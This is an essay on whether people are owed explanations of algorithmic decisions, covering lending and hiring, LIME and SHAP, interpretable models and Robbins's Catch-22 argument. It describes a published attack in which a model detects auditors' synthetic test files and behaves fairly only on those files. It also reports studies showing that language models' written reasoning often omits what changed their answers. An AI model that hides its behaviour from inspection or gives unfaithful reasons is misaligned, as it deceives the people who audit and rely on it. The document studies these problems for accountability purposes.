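Vredenburgh concedes that in hiring, the duty to explain can begin only after someone has found a suspicious pattern. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a pattern is suspicious if one group's hiring rate is 80% or less of the most successful group's. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 men who apply and 38 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 76% of the men's, and the employer has to justify its procedure. Vredenburgh thinks this catches discrimination better than asking every employer for its motives, which are hard to verify in a single case. That may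 well be true, but it means that in hiring the right protects applicants as a group more than it protects each of them, because a woman whom the employer wrongly rejected would get no explanation until someone had compared the hiring rates.

### Whether anyone can supply the explanations

Taylor doubts that decision-makers can provide what the right requires. On Taylor's modest account, explaining a decision, at least in part, means identifying a factor without which it would have gone differently, in enough detail for the purpose at hand. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage and says that the applicant's lack of a long loan history made the difference. That is enough for someone who wants to know what to change, but someone who wants to know whether the bank's policy is fair also needs to know why loan history counts, since it might indicate responsible borrowing or merely correlate with wealth.

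Taylor sees two obstacles. First, it may be impossible to identify reliably which factors made the difference in a complex model. Second, people in cases like the mortgage want reasons, but a machine may have no more reasons for its decision than a cloud has for raining. An explanation available only to an ideal observer would not help, since actual people need to use it.

The objection that software has no reasons is less serious for Vredenburgh than it looks, because her right is a claim against the bank, and a bank can have a reason for a lending rule even if its software has none. Taylor answers that companies usually hide their reasons too. But a right to explanation would require them to disclose those reasons, so their present secrecy can't count against it. The harder case is one in which the bank has no reason of its own. If a model learned from past loans that loan history predicts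 repayment, perhaps nobody at the bank ever decided that loan history should count or knows what it stands for.

The technical obstacle does not show that the right is impossible to respect, either. A decision-maker that cannot explain its model can stop using it, and the real question is how much that would cost. Vredenburgh accepts this consequence for some decisions and sorts cases by what is at stake:

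- If the stakes are low, people have no right to an explanation.
- If the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or concerns something people are entitled to, the institution may not use an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to comply with its rules.
- If the stakes are high and the decision distributes a benefit, more abstract explanations are acceptable, because fairness requires only that competitors be equally well placed to meet the criteria.

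Vredenburgh's treatment of benefits is too permissive. If nobody can find out how a university's model awards scholarships, all the applicants are equally uninformed and so equally well placed. Vredenburgh does not intend to allow this, since she says that abstraction must not go so far as to undermine the right. But equality among competitors cannot rule it out, so she would have to appeal again to each person's interest in being able to plan.

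Vredenburgh also hopes that few cases will force the choice. She calls post hoc explanations of complex models "possible and cheap", but she also says that false explanations are useless or harmful, because people act on them and fail. She acknowledges the worry that a simple but misleading account could give people an illusion of understanding. Her claim about post hoc explanations therefore depends on technical evidence that they are true, which she mostly takes from others (see "Whether explanations of opaque models are true").

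### Who could use them, and who would pay

People may not understand an explanation even if it is true. Buijsman reports that in several experiments, people who saw common kinds of post hoc explanation became no better at predicting what a system would do, which suggests that the explanations had not helped them understand it. ("Whether explanations help people judge a decision" discusses these experiments.) Vredenburgh's proposal does not rely on giving people such explanations, but lending rules and the reasons for them can also be hard to follow.

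She argues that a simple explanation may be too crude to be useful, while only experts and people who can pay them will understand a detailed one. Tailoring the explanation to each person would solve both problems, but the decision-maker would have to collect a great deal of information about everyone and document every decision in minute detail.

Her solution is to combine high-level rules with free experts and advocates. When Indiana tried to automate decisions about welfare eligibility, people received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". According to a state senator, they could previously call a caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. A caseworker can explain the notice and argue on the person's behalf. An adviser who sees many clients can also notice patterns that no individual would. If dozens of people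 like Behm came to the same office with the same test result, somebody there might start asking employers about the test.

This is a good answer to the objection that laypeople cannot use explanations, and it does not require everyone to study credit policy. It also changes what the right consists of. If most people can use an explanation only through an adviser, a right to the explanation alone does little for them, and access to an adviser matters as much as the explanation itself.

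Advisers are also the expensive part. Vredenburgh argues that they need mostly general knowledge of how an institution works, which they can reuse across clients, and that for high-stakes benefits the "expert" could be an AI system, with human staff for appeals. She doesn't estimate the cost. States sometimes pay for this kind of help, as with legal aid and caseworkers, but the Indiana case shows that they also try to stop. The cost may well be tolerable for welfare and mortgages, but that is much harder to believe for every institution her argument covers.

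### The price in accuracy

A newer objection concerns a cost that falls on other decision-subjects as well as on decision-makers. Cordasco and Véliz, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, ask whether an interest in informed self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation, and conclude that it cannot. Their argument has three main steps:

1. An explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth about the decision, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently.
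2. Where decision-makers have to discover the criteria for a good decision and cannot lay them down in advance, explanations can be reliable and verifiable only at some cost in accuracy.
3. A general requirement to give such explanations would therefore make decisions systematically worse, and self-advocacy alone is not enough to justify that.

A panel choosing a theatre's artistic director may discover what it is looking for only as it meets the candidates. If it has to give reasons that outsiders can check, it can stick to criteria such as years of experience and past ticket sales, but it may then pass over the best person. Or it can trust its judgement and afterwards write down respectable criteria that outsiders could check but that were not the reasons for the choice. Cordasco and Véliz argue that this conflict arises for human decision-makers and that a structurally similar one arises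 in AI systems. A model that finds useful patterns nobody specified would lose some of them if its designers restricted it to criteria that people could state and verify.

This objection weakens the claim that the burden is tolerable more than any other, because better management or more funding would not remove the conflict. But it applies only where the criteria are open-ended. The criteria for a welfare benefit usually are not, since legislation states who qualifies. Lending is closer to welfare than to the theatre, because lenders know they want borrowers who repay, and FICO's use of simple statistical models suggests that they can predict repayment fairly well with methods people can follow. The objection applies more to hiring, promotion and university admissions.

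It is uncertain how much accuracy is lost by requiring explainability. Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear inverse relation between the two. Those results weaken the common assumption that simple models must be less accurate. They are weaker evidence against Cordasco and Véliz, because researchers can measure accuracy only where they already have a standard for the right answer.

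Initial accuracy is also an incomplete measure of the harm. Buijsman argues that procedures for correcting mistakes improve results over time, and that explanations help people use them. Suppose an opaque model makes 800 mistakes in 10,000 loan decisions and a simple scorecard makes 1,000. If applicants can get 50 of the opaque model's mistakes corrected and 300 of the scorecard's, the opaque model leaves 750 uncorrected mistakes and the scorecard leaves 700. These numbers are invented, and the opaque model would leave fewer mistakes if the gap in accuracy were large enough or too few challenges to the scorecard succeeded. But requiring explanations can reduce initial accuracy and still leave people better off.

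Vredenburgh could also reply that she asks only for high-level rules, which need not interfere with how the decision-maker chooses. The theatre could publish a general statement of what it values and go on using its judgement. That would reduce the loss of accuracy, but it would also make the explanation less useful to a rejected candidate, who could not check whether the panel had followed the statement. The dilemma between accuracy and usefulness therefore returns for open-ended decisions, and free experts do not resolve it, because they could not check whether the panel had followed the statement either.

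Cordasco and Véliz think that organisations sometimes owe people such an explanation for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. This view is closer to Vredenburgh's than it first appears, since she holds that self-advocacy matters because institutions cannot be fair or legitimate without it. The two sides still disagree about whether fairness requires explanations even when giving them would make the decisions worse, and about how many kinds of decision this requirement covers.

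### Consideration as a different basis

Self-advocacy concerns what people can do before and after a decision. Behrends and colleagues instead look for the wrong in how the decision-maker treats someone while making it, and they defend duties of consideration. Some of these duties are about evidence, and a decision-maker can fail people by being inaccurate, ignoring available evidence, or using morally inadmissible evidence. Others are practical and concern the rules for turning evidence into a decision and the decision-maker's regard for the person as an agent.

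This basis covers people whom Vredenburgh's argument reaches only indirectly. A patient with severe dementia cannot plan around a hospital's rules or argue with its managers, but the hospital can still wrong her by ignoring half her medical record. The loan applicant might likewise complain that the lender never looked at evidence it had that the late payment belonged to someone else, such as a different name on the account. That complaint would stand even if the applicant never intended to borrow again.

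None of this refutes any step of Vredenburgh's argument, since an institution can owe people both consideration and the means to speak up for themselves. But duties of consideration count more directly against using certain opaque systems than in favor of telling people anything. A lender could weigh all the admissible evidence carefully, reach a sound decision and send the applicant a one-word letter. The lender would have given the applicant due consideration, but neither the applicant nor a regulator could know that without a true account of what the lender and its model had done.

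## Whether explanations of opaque models are true

A lender that cannot follow its own model can still probe it from outside. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. Both feed the model altered versions of one applicant's file and use the resulting scores to estimate how much each entry contributed to the applicant's score. The lender can turn these estimates into sentences in a letter.

### How LIME fits a simple model around one case

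Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the hope that even a very complicated model behaves simply for files close to the one in question, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. The method has five steps:

1. Make many copies of the file, each with some entries removed at random.
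2. Run the opaque model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the scores, usually a sum with one number per entry, so that the heavily weighted copies matter most.
5. Report the numbers in that sum as the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

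Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The opaque model gives each copy the score f(z) and the simple model gives it g(z), so the squared difference measures how far apart the two scores are. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original file and σ is a width that somebody has to choose. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the explanation short.

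The loan file has only two relevant entries, so there are four possible copies. Suppose LIME samples them equally often, and that a copy with one entry removed has a quarter of the full file's weight and a copy with both removed has a sixteenth. The best-fitting sum then starts at 0.764 and subtracts 0.18 for high debt and 0.23 for the late payment, which gives 0.354, very close to the real score of 0.35. With a much larger σ, all four copies would count almost equally, and the amounts subtracted would be about 0.15 and 0.20, even though the model and the file are the same.

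Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no faithful simple model may exist if the opaque model is erratic even on inputs close to the case being explained. They suggested estimating how well the simple model fits and showing users that estimate. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) added that fitting a LIME explanation itself involves several sources of uncertainty, which users should not overlook.

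### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a year later, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The method starts from a reference score, adds the applicant's entries one at a time, and notes how much each one changes the score. Because the change can depend on which entries are already there, SHAP averages over every possible order. The share of entry i is:

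φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of entries, and the sum runs over every set S of entries that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the score when i joins the entries in S. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly those entries come before i. With two entries there are two orders, so each counts for half. If the typical applicant's 0.70 is the reference score, the calculation for the refused applicant is:

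| Order | Change from high debt | Change from late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.70 to 0.60: −0.10 | 0.60 to 0.35: −0.25 |
| Late payment first | 0.55 to 0.35: −0.20 | 0.70 to 0.55: −0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.15 | −0.20 |

The two values add up to −0.35, which is the whole fall from 0.70 to 0.35. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way of dividing the credit that has three desirable properties: the shares add up to the model's actual output, an absent entry gets no share, and an entry's share never falls when the model changes so that the entry matters at least as much as before. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three.

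An applicant who saw these numbers would learn, correctly, that both entries lowered the score and that the late payment lowered it somewhat more. That might be enough to make them check the late payment. But they could easily misread the numbers as a forecast of how the score would change if an entry were removed. Adding 0.20 back to 0.35 gives 0.55, whereas the model gives 0.60 to a file without the late payment. The model subtracts an extra 0.10 when both entries are present, and SHAP splits this penalty equally between them, although removing either entry would remove all of it. If the lender's threshold were 0.58, an applicant who misread the numbers this way would wrongly conclude that removing the late payment could not get them the loan.

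The SHAP values would also be the same for someone who really had paid late. SHAP divides up the score the model gave the file, and no calculation on the file alone can show that an entry belongs to someone else.

### Models built to hide what they do

LIME and SHAP share a weakness that a dishonest decision-maker can exploit. The altered files they create are often unrealistic, such as one for a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) realised in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model could detect such files and produce fair results only for them.

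Each model had three parts. The first decided purely by race or gender. The second used only harmless information. The third, a detector trained to tell real files from artificial ones, sent real files to the first part and artificial ones to the second. The table shows how often a harmless factor replaced race or gender as the most important one in the explanation.

| Dataset | What decided real cases | LIME misled | SHAP misled |
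|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants in Florida) | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% |

Discrimination was harder to hide from SHAP. When the harmless part of the model used two entries instead of one, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% on the COMPAS data and 71% on the communities data. The models designed to get past SHAP also matched the openly discriminatory model on only 75% to 91% of real cases, compared with 100% for those designed to get past LIME. A model built to get past LIME did not get past SHAP, so an inspector who tried both would have had a better chance of detecting the discrimination.

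Researchers have since worked on defences against this attack, including *SHLIME* (2025). But the attack would do little to hide discrimination from someone with access to the results. If a lender decided purely by gender, it would approve one group and refuse the other, and anybody who counted the approvals by gender would notice. Slack and colleagues established a narrower but still important point, that a harmless-looking explanation is no evidence that the model is harmless.

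### Methods that disagree about the same case

Even when users are honest, explanation methods often give them different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, 21 of whom had often seen them disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

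The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven entries per person, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the entries in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on the German Credit data, which has twenty entries, and worse still on news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the most important words in the same position. The methods also tended to disagree more when the model was more complex. Images were a partial exception, since LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions of a picture mattered, but the other methods, which work pixel by pixel, hardly agreed at all.

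Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

Explanations can disagree without any of them being false. LIME describes how the score changes near one file, and SHAP describes how the file differs from a reference. In the loan case, "−0.18" and "−0.15" are both correct for high debt because they answer slightly different questions. Developers who know which question they are asking may find both useful. An applicant whose letter says that debt was the main reason does not know which question the lender asked, or that there was more than one.

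Agreement between explanation methods would not prove that the explanations are true. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods conflict less, and treats the amount of disagreement as something the developer can set. But if methods agree because the model was trained to make them agree, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had agreed independently.

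### A lender that can choose its explanation

Disagreement between explanation methods matters most when the person choosing the method has a stake in the answer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones. A developer looking for faults in a model wants the most revealing explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used LIME to show that a program that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. In an adversarial setting, a bank that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation the customer cannot use against it.

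Bordt and colleagues argue as follows:

1. In adversarial settings, the provider of an explanation benefits from one that nobody can contest.
2. A complicated model has no single true account of how much each entry contributed, so many accounts are equally defensible.
3. The provider chooses the method, its settings, the model and the reference group, and each choice changes the account.
4. So the provider can pick a convenient explanation without breaking any rule or telling any detectable lie.
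5. An examiner with enough access to check the explanations could test the model's decisions directly and would not need the explanations.

Their experiments mostly support the third premise. Four methods gave visibly different explanations of one person's income prediction. One assigned much of the importance to the first of twelve entries, while another assigned the most to the ninth. On diabetes data, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on which model made it. Counterfactual explanations leave just as much room for choice, since the researchers found more than 100 for each person in the German Credit data.

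The choice of a reference group is the easiest to abuse. When the loan applicant is compared with the typical applicant, SHAP attributes more of the shortfall to the late payment than to high debt. But suppose the lender compares the applicant with people who have a late payment and ordinary debt. The reference score is now 0.55, SHAP gives high debt −0.20, and the late payment gets zero because everyone in the comparison group has one. The lender could truthfully write that, compared with similar customers, debt accounts for the entire shortfall. The applicant would then pay down debt and never check the late payment, which is the one entry that is wrong.

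The second premise is true of dividing a score among its causes, but not of everything one might want to know about a model. There is no uniquely correct way to split the extra 0.10 between debt and the late payment, or to divide responsibility for a fire between the match and the petrol. But this file would score 0.60 without the late payment, whichever explanation method is used. A regulator worried about convenient explanations could require lenders to report what happens when they remove each negative entry in turn, which would leave them much less to choose. This becomes unwieldy for a file with hundreds of overlapping entries, where removing any one may change nothing.

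The conclusion is convincing for examiners. A regulator that can submit test files would learn more about discrimination by varying the applicants' race or gender than by reading explanations the lender has picked. But an applicant with one letter and no access to the model can't run such tests, and a selective explanation may be the only information they have. Bordt and colleagues give the applicant a reason to distrust that explanation but don't offer a substitute.

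### The charge of "fool's gold"

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) go further and call post hoc explanations "fool's gold". They object that such explanations are not unique, not sincere and produced only after the fact, so people who act on them will make mistakes.

Their main example is an imaginary law school that admits students based on a test score and college grades. A neural network makes 6 mistakes in 150 cases and a simple formula makes 9, so the school uses the network and explains its decisions with a straight-line approximation. The line is accurate for average applicants. But an applicant with a very high test score of 175 would conclude that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires 3.4. The school could draw a different line for her, as LIME would, but then two rejected applicants who compared their letters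 might find that the school had described two incompatible rules.

Babic and Cohen show what is insincere about this by comparing the software to a judge's clerk. A prisoner who has been refused parole asks why. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone granted parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that not having one was the reason. The judge may never have thought about diplomas. If everyone granted parole had happened to wear a blue T-shirt, the clerk could have cited that instead.

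The comparison understates what LIME can show, because the clerk only looks for patterns in past decisions, whereas LIME runs the model again on altered files. If changing the colour of the T-shirt never changes the output, LIME will give the T-shirt a number close to zero. A clerk with the same power could ask the judge to decide the case again as if the prisoner had the diploma, and her answer would be good evidence about what mattered.

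The charge applies better to other methods. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, measures how learning an entry changes the expected score, so an entry the model never uses can get credit if it is correlated with one the model does use. SHAP software commonly avoids this by treating the entries as independent, but that produces the unrealistic files that Slack and colleagues exploited. Someone who merely fits a simple formula to a model's past outputs is in the clerk's position. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accuses ProPublica of mistaking such a formula for the model itself. Its journalists approximated COMPAS, a secret program that predicts reoffending, with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated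 with race.

Babic and Cohen also consider an objection from Gillian Hadfield, who argues that a bank owes its customers legitimate reasons for a refusal, whether or not those reasons produced it. They reply with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and each time cites a lack of remorse, a factor she ignores when the defendant is white. Each of her opinions looks acceptable on its own. They accept that courts tolerate this risk with human judges, who cannot reliably report why they decided as they did. But that excuse does not apply to models, because developers can build one whose workings people can inspect.

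This is nearly the opposite of what the same two authors argued with Savulescu in 2026, when they used appeal courts to show that motivating reasons matter little. Both papers favour simple models where those work, which reduces the conflict between them. Where a simple model would work, the earlier argument is better, because the lender can give the true reasons and has no good excuse for offering substitutes.

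### Using models that need no second model

Rudin argues that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones. Her main reason is that a post hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, since a perfect match would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are. She would call most of these explanations "summary statistics" or "trends" instead.

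That argument works against a simple formula offered as a description of the whole model, but a statement about an opaque model can be incomplete and still true. "Without the late payment you would have scored 0.60" is accurate, for example, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model.

Rudin's second argument, about errors in the data, fits the loan case better. A COMPAS score uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake, and neither the defendant nor the judge can easily see whether it mattered. She reports that a model with three rules predicts rearrest equally well, and a defendant can check the facts it uses in a minute. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anybody with more than three.

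It is also easy to see what is objectionable about the first rule, which counts against every young man who comes before the court, whatever his record. An interpretable model guarantees a true explanation but not a justified decision. Using the four-line table, the lender would have refused the same applicant because of the same false entry.

### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. In theory, whether they conflict depends on the problem. Dziugaite and Ben-David (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat an interpretability requirement as a restriction on which models a developer may choose. The restriction may exclude the most accurate model, but with limited data it can also prevent the developer from choosing a complex one that fits chance patterns in the sample. According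 to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), there is a trade-off only if none of the accurate models is interpretable.

For data in tables, interpretable models seem to be less accurate than opaque ones only in a minority of cases. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) describes a test of many models on nearly 100 datasets, in which interpretable models lost no accuracy on about 70%. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, also mentions a simple model for predicting loan defaults that came within 1% of a complex one. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, where the best opaque models beat the best interpretable one by an average of less than 5%. The review calls this a limited penalty. But a gap of three percentage points would mean 300 more mistakes in 10,000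 loan decisions, so calling the penalty limited is a judgement that depends on who the mistakes affect.

Whether opaque models are more accurate also depends on how accuracy is measured. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues trained two interpretable and two opaque kinds of model to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing and to estimate house prices in King County, Washington. The interpretable and opaque models performed about equally on general measures, but the opaque ones did better on a measure designed for the task, such as how many of the top-ranked 25% of cases really needed attention. That measure matters to a school that can afford tutors for only a quarter of its students. Bell and colleagues also found that users understood the interpretable models no better than the opaque ones, which weakens the case for choosing a model by its type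 alone.

Rudin's best reply comes from her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved the predictions by much more than that when they could see what a model was doing, because they could then find mistakes in the data. Comparisons on fixed datasets miss this benefit because the data are never corrected. In lending, where credit files are known to contain errors, finding such mistakes could matter more than a small initial advantage in performance.

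Text and images are much harder. Rudin concedes that neural networks are far more accurate at recognising images and that it is hard even to define an interpretable model for photographs. She still thinks designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The usual post hoc explanation of an image model highlights the parts of the image that affected the output. In one of her examples, the highlighted areas were nearly identical for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so they showed which pixels mattered but not how the model used them.

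Babic and Cohen do not call for a general ban on opaque models because they worry that it would hold back innovation, especially in medicine. They would prohibit such models only in certain cases where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake. The evidence supports a stricter rule for credit scoring and similar uses of tabular data, under which decision-makers would have to show that no interpretable model does nearly as well before using an opaque one.

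### Language models that state their own reasons

No short scorecard can replace a language model, but a language model can write out reasons for its own output. An employer that uses one to screen job applications can ask for a recommendation with an explanation and will get a fluent paragraph that needs no interpreting. Many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. But the same opaque model writes these texts, and they can be persuasive without describing what produced the recommendation.

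Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is true by adding something to a question that changes the model's answer and checking whether its stated reasons mention the addition. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and supported the choice with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. In a second version, the person asking suggested an answer, and the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

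Models trained to reason at length did better, but their written reasoning still usually left out what had changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Acknowledgements were rarer on harder questions.

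Those percentages come from quiz questions and models that newer ones have replaced, so they are a poor guide to how often a current hiring or lending system would leave out the real reason. They do show that a model's own account is not sufficient evidence. An employer who wants to know whether an applicant's name affected a recommendation has to change the name and run the application again several times, since a language model's output can vary between runs. If the recommendation changes with the name but the stated reasons never mention it, the employer could not have discovered the name's effect from those reasons alone.

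## The argument that requiring explanations makes machine learning redundant

Robbins argues that requiring explanations of AI in general would be a mistake even if engineers solved these technical problems and could truthfully explain every opaque model's outputs. He argues first that decisions that could harm someone need explaining, whether a person or a machine makes them, so the requirement should apply to those decisions rather than to AI. He argues second that anyone who knows enough to use an explanation of such a decision could have written ordinary software to make the decision, without machine learning.

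### Which decisions need explaining

Robbins thinks the principle of explicability is wrong to require AI in general to be explicable, just as it would be silly to require this of children in general. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation when she hits her brother, but nobody minds if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. Banks, for example, use machine learning to spot suspicious card payments. A false alarm locks the card until the customer confirms the payment, which is annoying, but the customer makes the final decision and doesn't need to know what set off the alarm.

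Robbins also describes software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. By his figures, it is right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and is about 30 seconds faster. A general duty to explain would take it out of service. Robbins overstates his case when he says the software cannot cause harm because an operator without it would have missed the same cases. He acknowledges in a footnote that operators may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one. But an explanation would do little to prevent this, since operators have no time to read one during a call.

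Few defenders of explicability want it to apply to credit card fraud alerts. Floridi and colleagues limited their recommendation to socially significant decisions. Robbins replies that once someone specifies which decisions are socially significant, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI.

Potential harm can't be the only test of whether a system needs to be explained, however. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) says explanations are unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have tested a system thoroughly enough in real use to trust it. One of its examples is the software that keeps aircraft from colliding, where a mistake could kill hundreds of people. The paper argues that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want a system to do. That would be why a loan decision needs an explanation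 and the aircraft software, which could do far more harm, doesn't.

### The defence of explicability in medicine

Doctors also make decisions they can't fully explain, so critics ask why a principle of explicability should single out AI. Adams answers that the norms and habits of the medical profession often reveal the reasons for a doctor's decision even when the doctor can't state them, and that models have no comparable background. This gives some support to a principle specific to AI. But professional norms that explain how doctors usually decide don't explain why one doctor ignored them and sent a particular patient home, which is the kind of decision a patient would most want explained.

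In *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, Herzog (2022) argues that explicable algorithms strengthen autonomy, beneficence and fairness. They do so in patients' direct contact with physicians and, over the longer term, through what medicine learns from the algorithms. Robbins can accept much of this. He agrees that explanations can be useful, especially to researchers, but objects to making them compulsory.

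*"Just" accuracy?* (2022) defends a narrower requirement. It accepts that medical AI does not always have to be explainable, but argues that procedural fairness demands explanations when AI helps to allocate medical resources. This defence is better because no test will show a patient that her place in the queue for a kidney was fair, whereas later tests may reveal that a doctor misread a scan. The defence also concedes the first part of Robbins's argument, since the requirement now depends on the kind of decision. Babic and colleagues also agree with Robbins on this, and name the allocation of scarce resources, automated legal judgments and the use of AI on the battlefield as likely cases for mandatory justification.

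*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) systematically reviewed the arguments in the wider medical debate and found no clear agreement on whether systems that support clinical decisions must be explainable.

Robbins is right that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, but it doesn't follow that AI deserves no special attention. A lender can question a loan officer and read the code of an ordinary program, but neither approach works with an opaque model.

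### The catch

Robbins names his second argument after Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, in which airmen can get out of flying bombing missions only if they are insane, but asking to get out proves that they are sane. His version runs as follows:

1. A decision that could harm someone requires an explanation, so that a person can accept or overrule it.
2. The explanation must state the considerations that led to the decision.
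3. A person can use the explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable.
4. Anyone who knows which considerations are acceptable can write them into ordinary software, whose reasoning is open to inspection.
5. So wherever an explanation of machine learning would be useful, nobody needs machine learning.

He concludes that machine learning should not make decisions that require explanations. Lenders could still automate their decisions, but only with rules that people had written.

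### Knowing what counts but not how much

Babic and colleagues reject this argument in a footnote. They point out that a law school could agree that only college grades and admission test scores should count, without knowing which combination of the two identifies the most talented students. Machine learning could help find that combination.

Suppose a school has one place left and two applicants, Ana and Ben. On a scale from 0 to 100, Ana has 90 for grades and 60 for the test, while Ben has 70 for grades and 80 for the test. Who gets the place depends on how the school combines the two scores.

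| Weight on grades | Weight on test | Ana's total | Ben's total | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 78 | 74 | Ana |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 | 75 | Tie |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 72 | 76 | Ben |

Someone who checked only whether the school used acceptable considerations would approve every row. The fourth premise is therefore false as stated, because a list of acceptable considerations is not enough to write the program.

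The example also shows a problem with leaving the weights to a model. A model finds the weights that best predict some outcome in past data, but no school has a record of who its "most talented" students were, so it has to choose a substitute. Suppose that weighting the test more heavily best predicts first-year law grades, while weighting college grades more heavily best predicts who will pass the bar exam. The school's choice between these outcomes then decides whether it admits Ben or Ana, and the rejected applicant can fairly ask for the reasons. The school would have to show that the weights predict the outcome well and that it was right to aim for that outcome. It might also have to answer the complaint that a heavy weight on the test favours people who can afford coaching. So the weights need normative reasons as much as the considerations do.

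Robbins has a good answer to the footnote, though, because he allows machine learning as a research tool. He imagines a diagnostic model that relies on a very specific eye colour. Doctors could not tell at first whether this was an acceptable consideration, but they could test it and, if it proved reliable, write it into ordinary software. The law school could likewise use machine learning once to find its weights, then publish them and rank the applicants with a spreadsheet. Machine learning would have been useful, but only before the school started making decisions.

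This answer works as long as people can write the weights down. In the loan case, the effect of a late payment depends on the applicant's debt, but a four-line table can record that. If a model used two hundred entries and the weight of each depended on many others, no loan officer could review the table. The lender would then have to choose between the opaque model and a simpler one that might be less accurate.

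### Spotting a bad reason

A reviewer needs less knowledge than the third premise assumes. In Robbins's own example, a model refuses a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A loan officer can reject that explanation without a complete list of what lenders may consider. The officer can also know that height is irrelevant without knowing how to write a lending program. An explanation can therefore be useful to people who could not have written a program to replace the model.

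*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests why this situation is common. It notes that developers may be unable to list every undesirable output in advance and may not think of some biases until they see them. Its example is word embeddings, which represent words as numbers based on how people use them in text. Nobody set out to build gender bias into them, but the data contained it, and people noticed it only afterwards. Robbins thinks an explanation helps people who already know what they are looking for, whereas on this view people need explanations largely because they don't know what to look for.

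The eye-colour example shows that people sometimes can't tell whether a reason is bad. They may also miss a proxy for race, particularly one that combines several harmless-looking entries. So an explanation may give a reviewer grounds for overruling a decision, but if nothing in it looks objectionable, that is only weak evidence that the decision was justified.

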